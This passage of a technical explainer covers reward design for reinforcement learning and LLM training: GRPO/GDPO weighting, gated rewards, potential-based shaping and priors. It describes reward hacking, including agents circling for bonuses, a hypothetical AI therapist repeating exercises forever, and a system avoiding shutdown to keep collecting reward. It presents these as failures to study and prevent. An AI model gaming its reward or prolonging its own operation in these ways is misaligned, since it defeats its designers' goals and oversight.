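The weight works as intended only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. When all the answers tie on the main reward, the secondary reward alone determines the GRPO update, much as it would under a strict ordering of the two rewards. If the answers are all correct, this is what a designer who wants a tie-break intends. If they are all wrong, it can do harm, because a tie among four answers does not mean that short and long answers are equally likely to succeed. When the model answers a hard question correctly 10 per cent of the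 time, all four answers will be wrong in 66 per cent of groups, and training on those groups shortens the answers even if long ones succeed more often.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the weight, because the advantages become λ/2 and −λ/2. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to use software tools. The main reward, for calling the right tool correctly, ranged from −3 to 3, and the secondary reward, for using the right format, was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format in 76 per cent of test answers, and the version without the division never did. Accuracy was about the same, at 30 per cent with the division and 29 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that the change makes training unstable. The format reward may also have been too small to matter beside a main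 reward with six times its range.

### Standardising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which standardises the two rewards separately within the group and applies the weight afterwards:

advantage = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r) + λ (q − mean of q) / (standard deviation of q)

GDPO then standardises these sums again over the whole batch (all the questions in one training step). In the tied group of four wrong answers, the main part is zero and the secondary part is λ or −λ. If the batch consists of that group and the mixed group from the table, a short wrong answer in the tied group gets an advantage of 0.82 at λ = 1, 0.58 at λ = 0.5 and 0.14 at λ = 0.1. The weight now has an effect, but only because the batch also contains the mixed group. If every group were tied like this, the last step would cancel λ again.

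Separate standardisation also changes what the weight means. In GRPO, being short is worth λ times as much as being correct. In GDPO, it is worth

λ × (standard deviation of r) / (standard deviation of q)

times as much, which can be more than λ when few answers are short. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which eight are correct and only one is short, and the short one is wrong. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24. With λ = 0.5, the short wrong answer scores 0.94 before the final step, and each long correct answer scores 0.87. GRPO would have ranked the correct answers higher, because their total is 1 and the short answer's is 0.5. GDPO can therefore put the secondary reward first in a group where GRPO would not.

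GRPO has the opposite weakness, since a reward that varies more has more influence on the advantages. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found this when training models on mathematics without using the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's other answers agreed with a given answer, and the other how confident the model was in each word. When they added the rewards before standardising, the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. Standardising the rewards separately corrected the imbalance, but training still broke down around step 240 unless they added a penalty. This suggests that balancing two stand-ins for correctness does not make them safe to optimise.

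### Why training learns the easier reward first

Liu and colleagues also trained three models to solve competition mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The main reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the secondary reward was 1 for an answer within the limit. With equal weights, their smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, earned almost all of the secondary reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, but its accuracy fell. Under GDPO the accuracy recovered and kept rising, while under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

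The model can learn the easier reward first because it learns about a reward from a group of answers only if some of them earn that reward and others do not. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, only 15 per cent of groups of 16 contain a correct answer. If 14 per cent of its answers are short, 91 per cent of groups contain both short and long ones. Early in training on hard problems, the model therefore learns mostly about length.

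The researchers then lowered the length weight on a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, and tested it on AIME, a difficult American school competition. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a lower weight does not reliably put accuracy first when one reward is much easier to earn than the other.

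A simpler explanation does not involve difficulty. Suppose a long answer is correct with probability p and a short answer to the same problem with probability s. The average reward is s + λ for the short answer and p for the long one, so shortening raises the average reward whenever λ is greater than p − s. If shortening rarely lowers accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points, weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 should all have about the same effect. The order in which the model learned the rewards supports the researchers' account, but their weight experiment fits both explanations. GRPO's cancelling of the weight in tied groups could also contribute, but these runs used dynamic sampling, which in its original form discards groups that are all right or all wrong, so ties may have been rare.

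The length reward could lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's AIME accuracy fell from 63.7 per cent to 56.9 per cent after training with GDPO and equal weights, and to 54.6 per cent after GRPO. On the easier benchmarks, accuracy mostly rose or stayed about the same.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, found a similar pattern with a format reward. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with GDPO to answer science questions in a required format. On GPQA, a set of very hard questions, the share of answers in the right format rose from 48 to 86 per cent, while accuracy fell from 34 to 30 per cent. A four-point fall on a few hundred questions could be chance. GDPO did not consistently beat GRPO in the same experiments. Its overall score was 3.5 points higher on one model, 0.1 higher on another and 0.7 lower on a third.

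### Paying for the secondary reward only after the main one

Instead of lowering the weight, a designer can use a gated reward, which rewards the secondary objective only when the main reward reaches some threshold. Liu and colleagues changed their length reward so that it applied only to answers that were both short and correct. Four wrong answers then all receive no reward, so none of them gets an advantage. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME with a weight of 1.

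| Training | Correct (%) | Longer than 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods left the model less accurate than before training. The gate raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, to 2.3 points above the untrained model, but about one answer in eight exceeded the limit. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs, and the competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence by itself.

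On four other mathematics benchmarks, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. With GRPO, the gate improved accuracy only on AIME and lowered it by about a point on three of the others. The gate seems to matter most on hard problems, where a short answer is most likely to be wrong.

A gate ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, whatever the weight, but Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that it forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. With the gate, a model earns s(1 + λ) on average by writing short answers and p by writing long ones. If λ = 1, shortening raises the reward whenever s is more than half of p. A model that is correct 55 per cent of the time with long answers and 30 per cent with short ones earns 0.55 and 0.60 respectively, so it gets more reward by giving up 25 points of accuracy. The gate does prevent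 the model from being rewarded for short answers that are never correct. Without it, shortening would raise the reward even on a problem where s is zero, as long as λ is greater than p.

This calculation also suggests why the weight works better behind a gate. A short answer needs at least half the accuracy of a long one at λ = 1, and at least 80 per cent at λ = 0.25. Many problems probably fall between these limits. Lowering the gated weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of over-long answers, as a designer would expect.

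A gate can also leave the secondary objective with too little feedback. Liang and colleagues multiplied the correctness and format rewards, so an answer earned a reward only if it met both requirements. On GPQA, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model then produced the right format in 38 per cent of answers, almost the same as before training. When they added the rewards instead, the figure was 77 per cent. Accuracy was 27.9 per cent in both cases, so the gate did not protect the main task here.

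Gating one secondary reward does not limit the effect of another. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7B model to write programs that pass a set of tests, with a gated length reward, and then added an ungated reward for programs that run without errors. The belief behind the new reward is plainly true, since a program that crashes is useless, but the reward also favors programs that run without errors and do the wrong thing. With GDPO, adding it reduced errors on all four coding benchmarks, but the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four, so the harm may depend on how the training method combines the rewards.

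### A gate that works in reverse

The reward in *EvoIdeator*, the system for proposing research ideas, counts secondary items only if an idea meets fewer than four of the five primary ones. An idea that meets only three primary items can therefore outscore one that meets all five, by 7 points to 5.

The inversion affects ordinary revisions as well as extreme cases. An idea that meets three primary items and k secondary ones scores 3 + k. If a revision adds a fourth primary item, the secondary items no longer count and the score becomes 4. The revision leaves the score unchanged when k is 1 and lowers it when k is 2 or more.

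The test results suggest that many ideas are close to this point. After one round of feedback, ideas from the trained model met on average 3.2 of the five primary items and about 2.6 of the four secondary ones. These scores came from a different judge from the one used in training. An idea with three of each would lose two points by meeting a fourth primary item. Training still helped, since ideas from the untrained model met only 2.7 primary items. It is unknown whether a reward with the intended order would have improved the model more. The training code may also differ from the printed formula.

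The inversion also casts doubt on the paper's explanation for a weak result. The trained model kept to the length limits in 18 per cent of its ideas, compared with 33 per cent for the untrained model, and the paper attributes this to the priority of the primary items. But when an idea meets fewer than four primary items, the formula gives the same reward for correct length as for a feasible plan.

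### Weights that adapt, and weights within an answer

Several groups have since built on GDPO by letting the weights change during training. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, SAW, on models that translate questions into database queries. The models earned rewards for using the right format, writing a query that runs and getting the right result. The table gives the average percentage of correct results on six benchmarks, with the standard deviation across training seeds.

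| Method | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 70.9 ± 0.3 |
| GDPO | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 71.6 ± 0.3 |
| GDPO with SAW | 65.9 ± 0.9 | 72.2 ± 0.4 |
| MRTPO | 68.6 ± 0.2 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both models, though on the smaller one the difference was not much larger than the variation between seeds. Adapting the weights lowered the smaller model's average and raised the larger one's, so it can't reliably replace choosing them well.

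Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, addresses a problem that no choice of λ can solve. GRPO and GDPO give every token of an answer the same advantage. If a query has the right format and runs but selects the wrong column, the two secondary rewards can outweigh the penalty for the wrong result. Training then makes the whole query more likely, including the wrong column. Lowering λ would reduce the credit for the wrong column, but also for the right format.

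MRTPO instead sends each reward mainly to the tokens that determine it. For each reward, it runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with the information used to check that reward and once without it. It then measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token. For the reward that checks the result, this information is a correct query. Seeing that query changes the prediction most at the wrong column, so most of the penalty goes there. The tokens that set the format keep most of the credit for the format. Each reward's total over the answer stays the same, so the method changes where a secondary reward acts without changing λ.

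## Beliefs about means: shaping rewards and bonuses

A designer may have beliefs about what helps an agent reach its goal, as well as about properties of the finished answer such as correctness, brevity and format. For example, a designer who believes that a certain situation is a step towards the goal may reward the agent for reaching it. Researchers call this a shaping reward. It is tempting when the main reward comes late, because an agent that earns nothing until it succeeds can learn very little before it first succeeds by chance.

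In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on shaping, quotes their description of circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned the reward during the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal, and it was not penalized for riding away again.

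Google DeepMind (2020) describes a similar result in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track, and it kept circling to hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this. Such feedback corrects a fault after somebody has noticed it, but one form of shaping reward rules out this kind of fault in advance.

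### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added reward. In the form they recommend, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the designer believes the state to be. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns the main reward plus

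F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays when it falls back.

Klassen's slides illustrate this with a loop of states whose potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. We can picture the states as four places, A to D, on a ring road. From D the agent can ride on to A or turn off to the goal, where it earns a main reward of 10 and the ride ends. The table compares the potential-based reward for γ = 0.9 with a plain bonus that rewards every rise in potential and ignores falls.

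| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C to D | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| D to A | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Whole lap, discounted | | | 8.13 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, an agent that circles forever earns 8.13 every four steps, for a total value of 23.6 at A. At D, it can take the 10 and stop, or continue to A for a value of 21.3 after one step of discounting, so it keeps circling. A small enough weight on the bonus prevents this in every finite decision problem, and here the weight must be below 0.47. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, it must be below 0.045 because later laps count for more.

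With the potential-based reward, circling earns the agent nothing overall. Shaping subtracts 9 when the agent turns off at D, because the goal has a potential of zero, but it also subtracts 9 when the agent rides on to A. Turning off is therefore still better by 10, as it would be without shaping.

### Why the best policy does not change

The cancellation on the ring road happens on every path. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards, each discounted to the start, add up to

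(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does that of every later state. After T steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. The same holds from any later state, so the best actions there don't change either.

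The proof holds even if the potentials are wrong. A designer can assign a potential of 1,000 to a dead end without making it worth visiting, because the agent later loses everything it gained on entering. The weight doesn't matter either, because a potential multiplied by λ is another potential. Potential-based shaping is therefore exact at every weight, whereas an ordinary secondary reward is exact only below a threshold, if at all.

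Because of this guarantee, shaping cannot break ties. If two delivery rounds bring the same number of parcels and one uses quieter roads, a potential-based reward leaves them equal. Potential-based shaping suits a designer who believes that a state helps the agent reach the goal, but not one who wants the agent in that state for its own sake.

### Conditions, and the sense in which the form is necessary

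The cancellation requires the designer to use the agent's discount factor. Suppose the designer of the ring road leaves out γ and rewards plain differences in potential. The steps of a lap then earn 3, 3, 3 and −9. These add up to zero, but an agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the final penalty more heavily than the earlier gains, so each lap is worth 1.57. With a weight above about 2.4, the agent would again circle forever.

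Shaping can also go wrong at the end of an episode. If a time limit stops the ride at D and the designer has not set the final state's potential to zero, the agent keeps 6.56 for reaching D, even if being there achieved nothing. The designer has then added an ordinary reward for being in a promising state when time runs out.

Ng and colleagues also prove that their form is necessary. Any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the decision problem. (They set aside rescaling the main reward, which is always harmless.) The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If all routes between the same two states earned the same total bonus, the designer could define each state's potential as the bonus collected on the way there from a fixed starting point, and the bonus would be potential-based. A bonus of any other form must therefore reward one route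 more than another between the same two states. One can then construct a problem where the agent must choose between these routes and the main reward favours the route with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference in bonus, so the agent takes the worse route.

Other bonuses can still be harmless in some problems, as the plain bonus is on the ring road at a weight of 0.4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who knows how the states connect has more freedom, but in most applications the designer relies on the agent to learn this.

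### A means that pays better than the end

Rewarding good intermediate states can be unsafe even when the designer's beliefs are accurate, so the trouble is not limited to clumsy bonuses like those in the bicycle and boat examples. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with a three-state example.

In the common state, the agent earns 0 per step. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise stays there. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where it earns −1 per step and can stay or move on to the goal. At the goal it earns M, a large number, and then returns to the common state. The designer wants to maximize the agent's long-run average reward per step.

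Let ε = 0.01 and M = 20. An agent that always moves on spends 100 steps in the common state on average, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. In 102 steps it earns −1 + 20 = 19, so its average reward is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest any policy can achieve.

Now suppose the designer credits the intermediate state with a reward of x instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. An agent that keeps moving earns x + 20 every 102 steps, and one that stays in the intermediate state earns x at every step. Staying wins if

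x > (x + 20)/102

which means that x is above 20/101, or about 0.198. With a credit of 0.2, one hundredth of the reward at the goal, the agent waits next to the goal for ever and truly earns −1 per step, the worst result possible in this problem. It does so because each visit to the goal takes it back to the common state for about 100 steps, while it can collect the credit at every step.

### How slight the confusion can be

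Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's mistake as confusing reward with value. The value of a state, V, is how much more reward than the long-run average the agent will collect from that state onward if it acts optimally. Only differences in value matter, so the common state's value can be set to 0. The intermediate state then has a value of about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8. The intermediate state is nearly as valuable as the goal, even though its reward is −1, because the goal is one step away.

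A reward function confuses the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

The next table gives the result for several degrees of confusion, again with ε = 0.01 and M = 20.

| β | Credit per step for staying in the intermediate state | Average credit for always moving on | True average of the policy with more credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
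| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 0.38 | −1 |

The policy changes at a β of about 0.061. Below that, the confusion does no harm, and just above it the agent does as badly as it can. A designer who increased such a bonus gradually would see no warning in the agent's best policy before its performance collapsed.

The paper's first theorem states that there is no degree of confusion small enough to be safe in every version of the example. For any β above zero, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof in the Marklund and colleagues version of 2025 uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², but these bounds are cautious. For small ε and large M, the condition works out at roughly

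β > ε + 1/M

With ε = 0.001 and M = 1,000, a confusion of 0.2 per cent is enough. So the more valuable the goal and the longer the wait for another chance at it, the more precisely the designer has to separate the means from the end.

### Learning a means as an end from people's choices

A designer who doesn't write a bonus by hand can still make this mistake by learning the reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream in front of an AI assistant. She may like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

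A common method of reward learning shows a person two short stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes the person adds up the rewards within each stretch and chooses the one with the higher total, with some randomness. Marklund and colleagues assume people also add the value of the state in which each stretch leaves the agent.

Two single steps start from the same state, one going to the intermediate state and one back to the common state. A person who knows the problem will prefer the first, because it leaves the agent next to the goal. But the method explains this preference through rewards alone, and the only difference it can use is the state in which each step ends. It therefore infers that the intermediate state is itself rewarding.

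The second theorem shows that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if people compare single steps in this way, the comparisons link all the states, and the amount of data is unlimited. The confusion is then complete (β = 1). Marklund and colleagues prove this for any values people attribute to the states, so false beliefs about what leads to the goal shape the learned reward as much as true ones do.

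The third theorem applies this to the three-state example. An agent trained on the learned reward earns −1 on average whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. In the first theorem, slight confusion leads to disaster only if the reward at the goal is large, but complete confusion leads to disaster with almost any goal worth reaching. Longer stretches of behaviour contain more of the true reward, and the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

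Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues that found a related confusion in how people teach. People's feedback tended to express how good an action was compared with the best one available. An agent that treated this feedback as immediate reward could learn to remain in states that earned nothing.

### Where to expect it

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make a problem sensitive to this mistake:

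- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Marklund and colleagues find both in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to pass a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The agent can reach the goal only once, because that ends the level, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top rung. A video of the experiment shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits the explanation, but the reward model could also have been wrong for some other reason. In a second game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window. There the learned reward function seems to have rewarded near misses too, which Marklund and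 colleagues count as a separate fault.

They also describe an imaginary AI therapist for patients with compulsions such as constant handwashing. Human therapists ask these patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the reward were learned from therapists' transcripts, it would probably be given for the short exercises, because they lead to recovery. But a cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward, so an AI therapist that maximises it could repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

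Their last example is about shutdown. If people want a system to shut down and the learned reward credits the steps towards shutting down, the system can collect more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. This differs from the usual worry that a system will avoid shutdown because it could not pursue its other goals afterwards.

There is little evidence for this in real systems. The first and third theorems cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for practice, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The therapist and shutdown cases are thought experiments. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who saw the therapist's behaviour would correct it, but another intermediate goal might then take its place and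 need correcting too.

### The same belief as a reward and as a potential

Using the values directly as a reward ruins the three-state agent, but using them as a potential does no harm. Problems about long-run averages have no discounting, so the shaping reward is V(s′) − V(s). The agent gains about 18.6 on entering the intermediate state and 1.2 on entering the goal, and loses 19.8 on returning to the common state. It gains nothing extra by waiting in the intermediate state, because its potential does not change. The table gives the average reward per step for each way of adding the values to the true reward.

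| Behaviour | True reward | With the values as a reward | With the values as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 17.6 | −1 |

The designer's belief is true and is the same in the last two columns. Used directly as a reward, it gives the agent a bonus for being near the goal, which the agent can collect at every step. If the belief is used as a potential instead, the agent earns a bonus for moving closer to the goal and can earn it again only after moving away and taking a penalty.

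This also explains a result that Marklund and colleagues cite from Knox and colleagues (2024). Knox and colleagues considered a reward equal to each action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus that of the best action in the same state. Training on this reward preserves the best policies. With discounting, the advantage is the action's expected main reward plus γV(s′) − V(s), so this reward is potential-based shaping with the true values as potentials. But when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of test problems. Errors in an approximation need not cancel around a loop, and maximising the reward favours loops in which the errors add up to a positive total. A designer who wants the guarantee has to compute differences from a single table or formula for Φ, rather than have a model estimate the shaping reward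 for each step directly.

### What shaping still changes

If potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, it must be useful because of how it affects learning. On the ring road, an unshaped agent learns nothing until it first happens to turn off at D, while a shaped agent gets a signal from its first step.

How much this helps depends on the problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most earlier tests used small grids or systems with few dimensions, and compares the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were much more robust to changes in scale than ordinary shaping rewards. This robustness is expected in theory, since rescaling a potential doesn't change which policy is best. It may matter more than speed to a designer who lacks the resources to search for a weight.

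Some training methods cancel the benefit of shaping. When a language model writes an answer token by token, the state is the text so far. If finished answers have a potential of zero and there is no discounting, the shaping rewards for each answer add up to −Φ(question), which is the same for every answer to that question. GRPO gives each answer a single total and subtracts the group's mean, so shaping has no effect on training. If the method instead credits each token with the rewards that come after it, shaping shifts the credit by the same amount for every token the model could have written at that point, so the average update stays the same and only its noise changes. If finished answers keep their potential, shaping does affect GRPO, but only as an ordinary reward for the potential of the finished text.

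Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows exactly what happens in methods that learn a table of estimated action values Q(s, a), as the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues does. After each step, such a learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the main reward and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. With shaping, the error becomes

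r + γ(Φ(s′) + max Q(s′, ·)) − (Φ(s) + Q(s, a))

This equals the error of a learner without shaping whose estimates are higher by the potential of each state. If the unshaped learner starts with its estimates raised by that amount, the two make the same corrections at every step, so the potential acts as an initial guess about what each state is worth. Raising all the estimates in a state equally also keeps their order the same, so the two learners behave alike under most ways of choosing actions.

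Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which Marklund and colleagues quote, warns designers against using the reward to tell an agent how to achieve what they want. Potential-based shaping is consistent with that warning even though it adds to the reward, because it only changes the agent's initial value estimates.

A bad first guess still slows learning. Suppose the designer gives a potential of 50 to a worthless square in which the agent can only wait. With γ = 0.9 and a learner that corrects a tenth of each error, every step there lowers the estimate by 1 per cent, so the estimate takes 161 steps to fall below 10.

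A guess that is too low can do more lasting damage, because the agent may never collect the experience that would correct it. Suppose an agent at a junction can turn into a street worth 20 or one worth 12, and the designer has given the first a potential of 0 and the second 12. If the reward in the better street lies several steps in, a single visit hardly changes the estimates near the junction. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then settle on the worse street. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that taking the better street remains the best policy.

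## Beliefs as evidence instead of targets

A potential works as a first guess about each state, which experience can correct. Statisticians similarly write any kind of belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible models before any data arrive, and update it with the data. The resulting formula looks like a weighted sum of a main and a secondary loss, but the weight on the belief falls as data accumulate.

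### From a prior to a penalty

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model θ in the light of the data is proportional to

P(data | θ) × P(θ)

where the first factor is the probability that the model gives to the data and the second is the prior. The most probable model is therefore the one that minimises

−log P(data | θ) − log P(θ)

The first term is a loss. If the examples are independent, it is the sum of one loss per example. The second term is a penalty that is larger for models the designer considers less plausible. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero gives a squared penalty, so weight decay can express a belief that the parameters are probably small. Shi and colleagues relied on the same correspondence between priors and penalties when they treated secondary tasks as a surrogate prior.

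Suppose the delivery firm now measures the wait at traffic lights with a stopwatch. Single waits vary around the true average μ with a variance of 1. The drivers' estimate is two minutes, and the firm gives it a variance of 1 as well, because it thinks the drivers could easily be a minute out. After measurements x₁ to xₙ, the most probable μ minimises

½(x₁ − μ)² + … + ½(xₙ − μ)² + ½(μ − 2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

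μ = (n × average measurement + 2) / (n + 1)

The drivers' estimate counts as one extra measurement, so its share of the answer is 1/(n + 1).

In machine learning, designers usually average the main loss over the examples and keep λ fixed. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is (average measurement + 0.1 × 2)/1.1, and the drivers' share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, however many measurements there are. The table shows both estimates when the measurements average one minute.

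| Measurements | Drivers' share, prior | Estimate, prior | Drivers' share, λ = 0.1 | Estimate, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 9% | 1.09 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.1 | 9% | 1.09 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.01 | 9% | 1.09 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1.0001 | 9% | 1.09 |

When the loss is averaged over n measurements, this prior corresponds to a weight of 1/n. A fixed weight of 0.1 matches it only when there are ten measurements. With 10,000 measurements, the fixed weight gives the drivers' memory as much influence as 1,000 measurements.

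In general, the prior counts as k measurements, where k is the variance of a single measurement divided by the variance of the prior. With n actual measurements, the prior's share of the weight is k/(n + k). If the firm trusted the drivers to within about a tenth of a minute, k would be 100. To set k, the designer has to estimate how wrong the belief might be, which is easier than choosing λ.

A fixed weight is suitable when a designer wants something for its own sake, such as short answers, and does not want that preference to fade as more examples arrive. A claim that can turn out to be false should lose influence as evidence comes in.

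### What data cannot correct

Data can overturn a prior only if the prior gives the truth some probability. Suppose the firm considers only two possible waits, one minute and two minutes, and gives the true value of one minute a probability of one in a million. A typical measurement multiplies the odds in favour of one minute by about 1.65, so after about 28 measurements the two are equally likely. If the firm instead gives one minute a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however many measurements the firm takes. Vallon and colleagues imposed the clinicians' nine rules about prostate cancer as hard constraints, so no amount of data could overturn them either.

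The belief also keeps its full influence wherever the data can't distinguish between models. The firm's original records determine only that a + b = 3, where a is the time per kilometre and b the wait per light. If the firm has no belief about a and uses the drivers' prior for b, the most probable model is again a = 1, b = 2, however many records there are, because even a weight that shrinks as 1/n decides between models that fit the records equally well.

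The full distribution shows how uncertain a prediction is. The records have not reduced the uncertainty about b, which still has a standard deviation of one minute, and since a = 3 − b, a is just as uncertain. The prediction for the ten-kilometre motorway trip is therefore 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the true time of 20 is only one standard deviation away. A firm that keeps only the most probable model gets the same prediction of 10 minutes, but no indication that it could be far off.

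### Inferring what a person wants

Some questions stay open even with perfect data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that what a person wants is one of them. The paper splits behaviour into two unknowns, a reward R that represents what the person wants and a planner p that turns any reward into behaviour, so p includes the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). The paper assumes the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

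Any reward fits any behaviour, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Suppose a father always loses to his daughter at draughts. He may be playing badly while trying to win, or he may be losing on purpose. Watching him beat everybody else would not settle it, since he may want to lose only to her. If an assistant knows nothing about the true reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward on which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible assistant would.

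The usual remedy is a prior that favours simple explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They describe three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing and carries out the behaviour anyway.
- The person wants only to perform, at each moment, the action they do perform.
- The person wants to avoid every action they perform, and always chooses what they want least.

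A program for any correct explanation already produces the behaviour, and a few more lines turn it into one of these. A few lines also turn a sensible explanation into its negative, which has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. A few lines can matter under a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, but which of the two explanations is shorter depends on the programming language the observer picked.

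They also claim, but only as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. They argue that it would have to contain the exact size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple formula for them.

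These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but not that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complicated, and a person's real wants and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also apply too broadly. A law that lists every event would "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists use simplicity to find laws with great success. However, it is doubtful that a brain contains a separate reward in the way that physics has laws separate from starting conditions.

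The negated reward remains a problem either way, because an assistant that adopts it works against the person it serves, whereas writing a physical law with a double negative changes none of its predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rationally they act that observation can't supply. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance counts against the negated reward.

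### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward is also behaving in a way that others can interpret. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Their normative assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind. Formally, the probability that a designer with a given true reward writes a particular stated reward is proportional to

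exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

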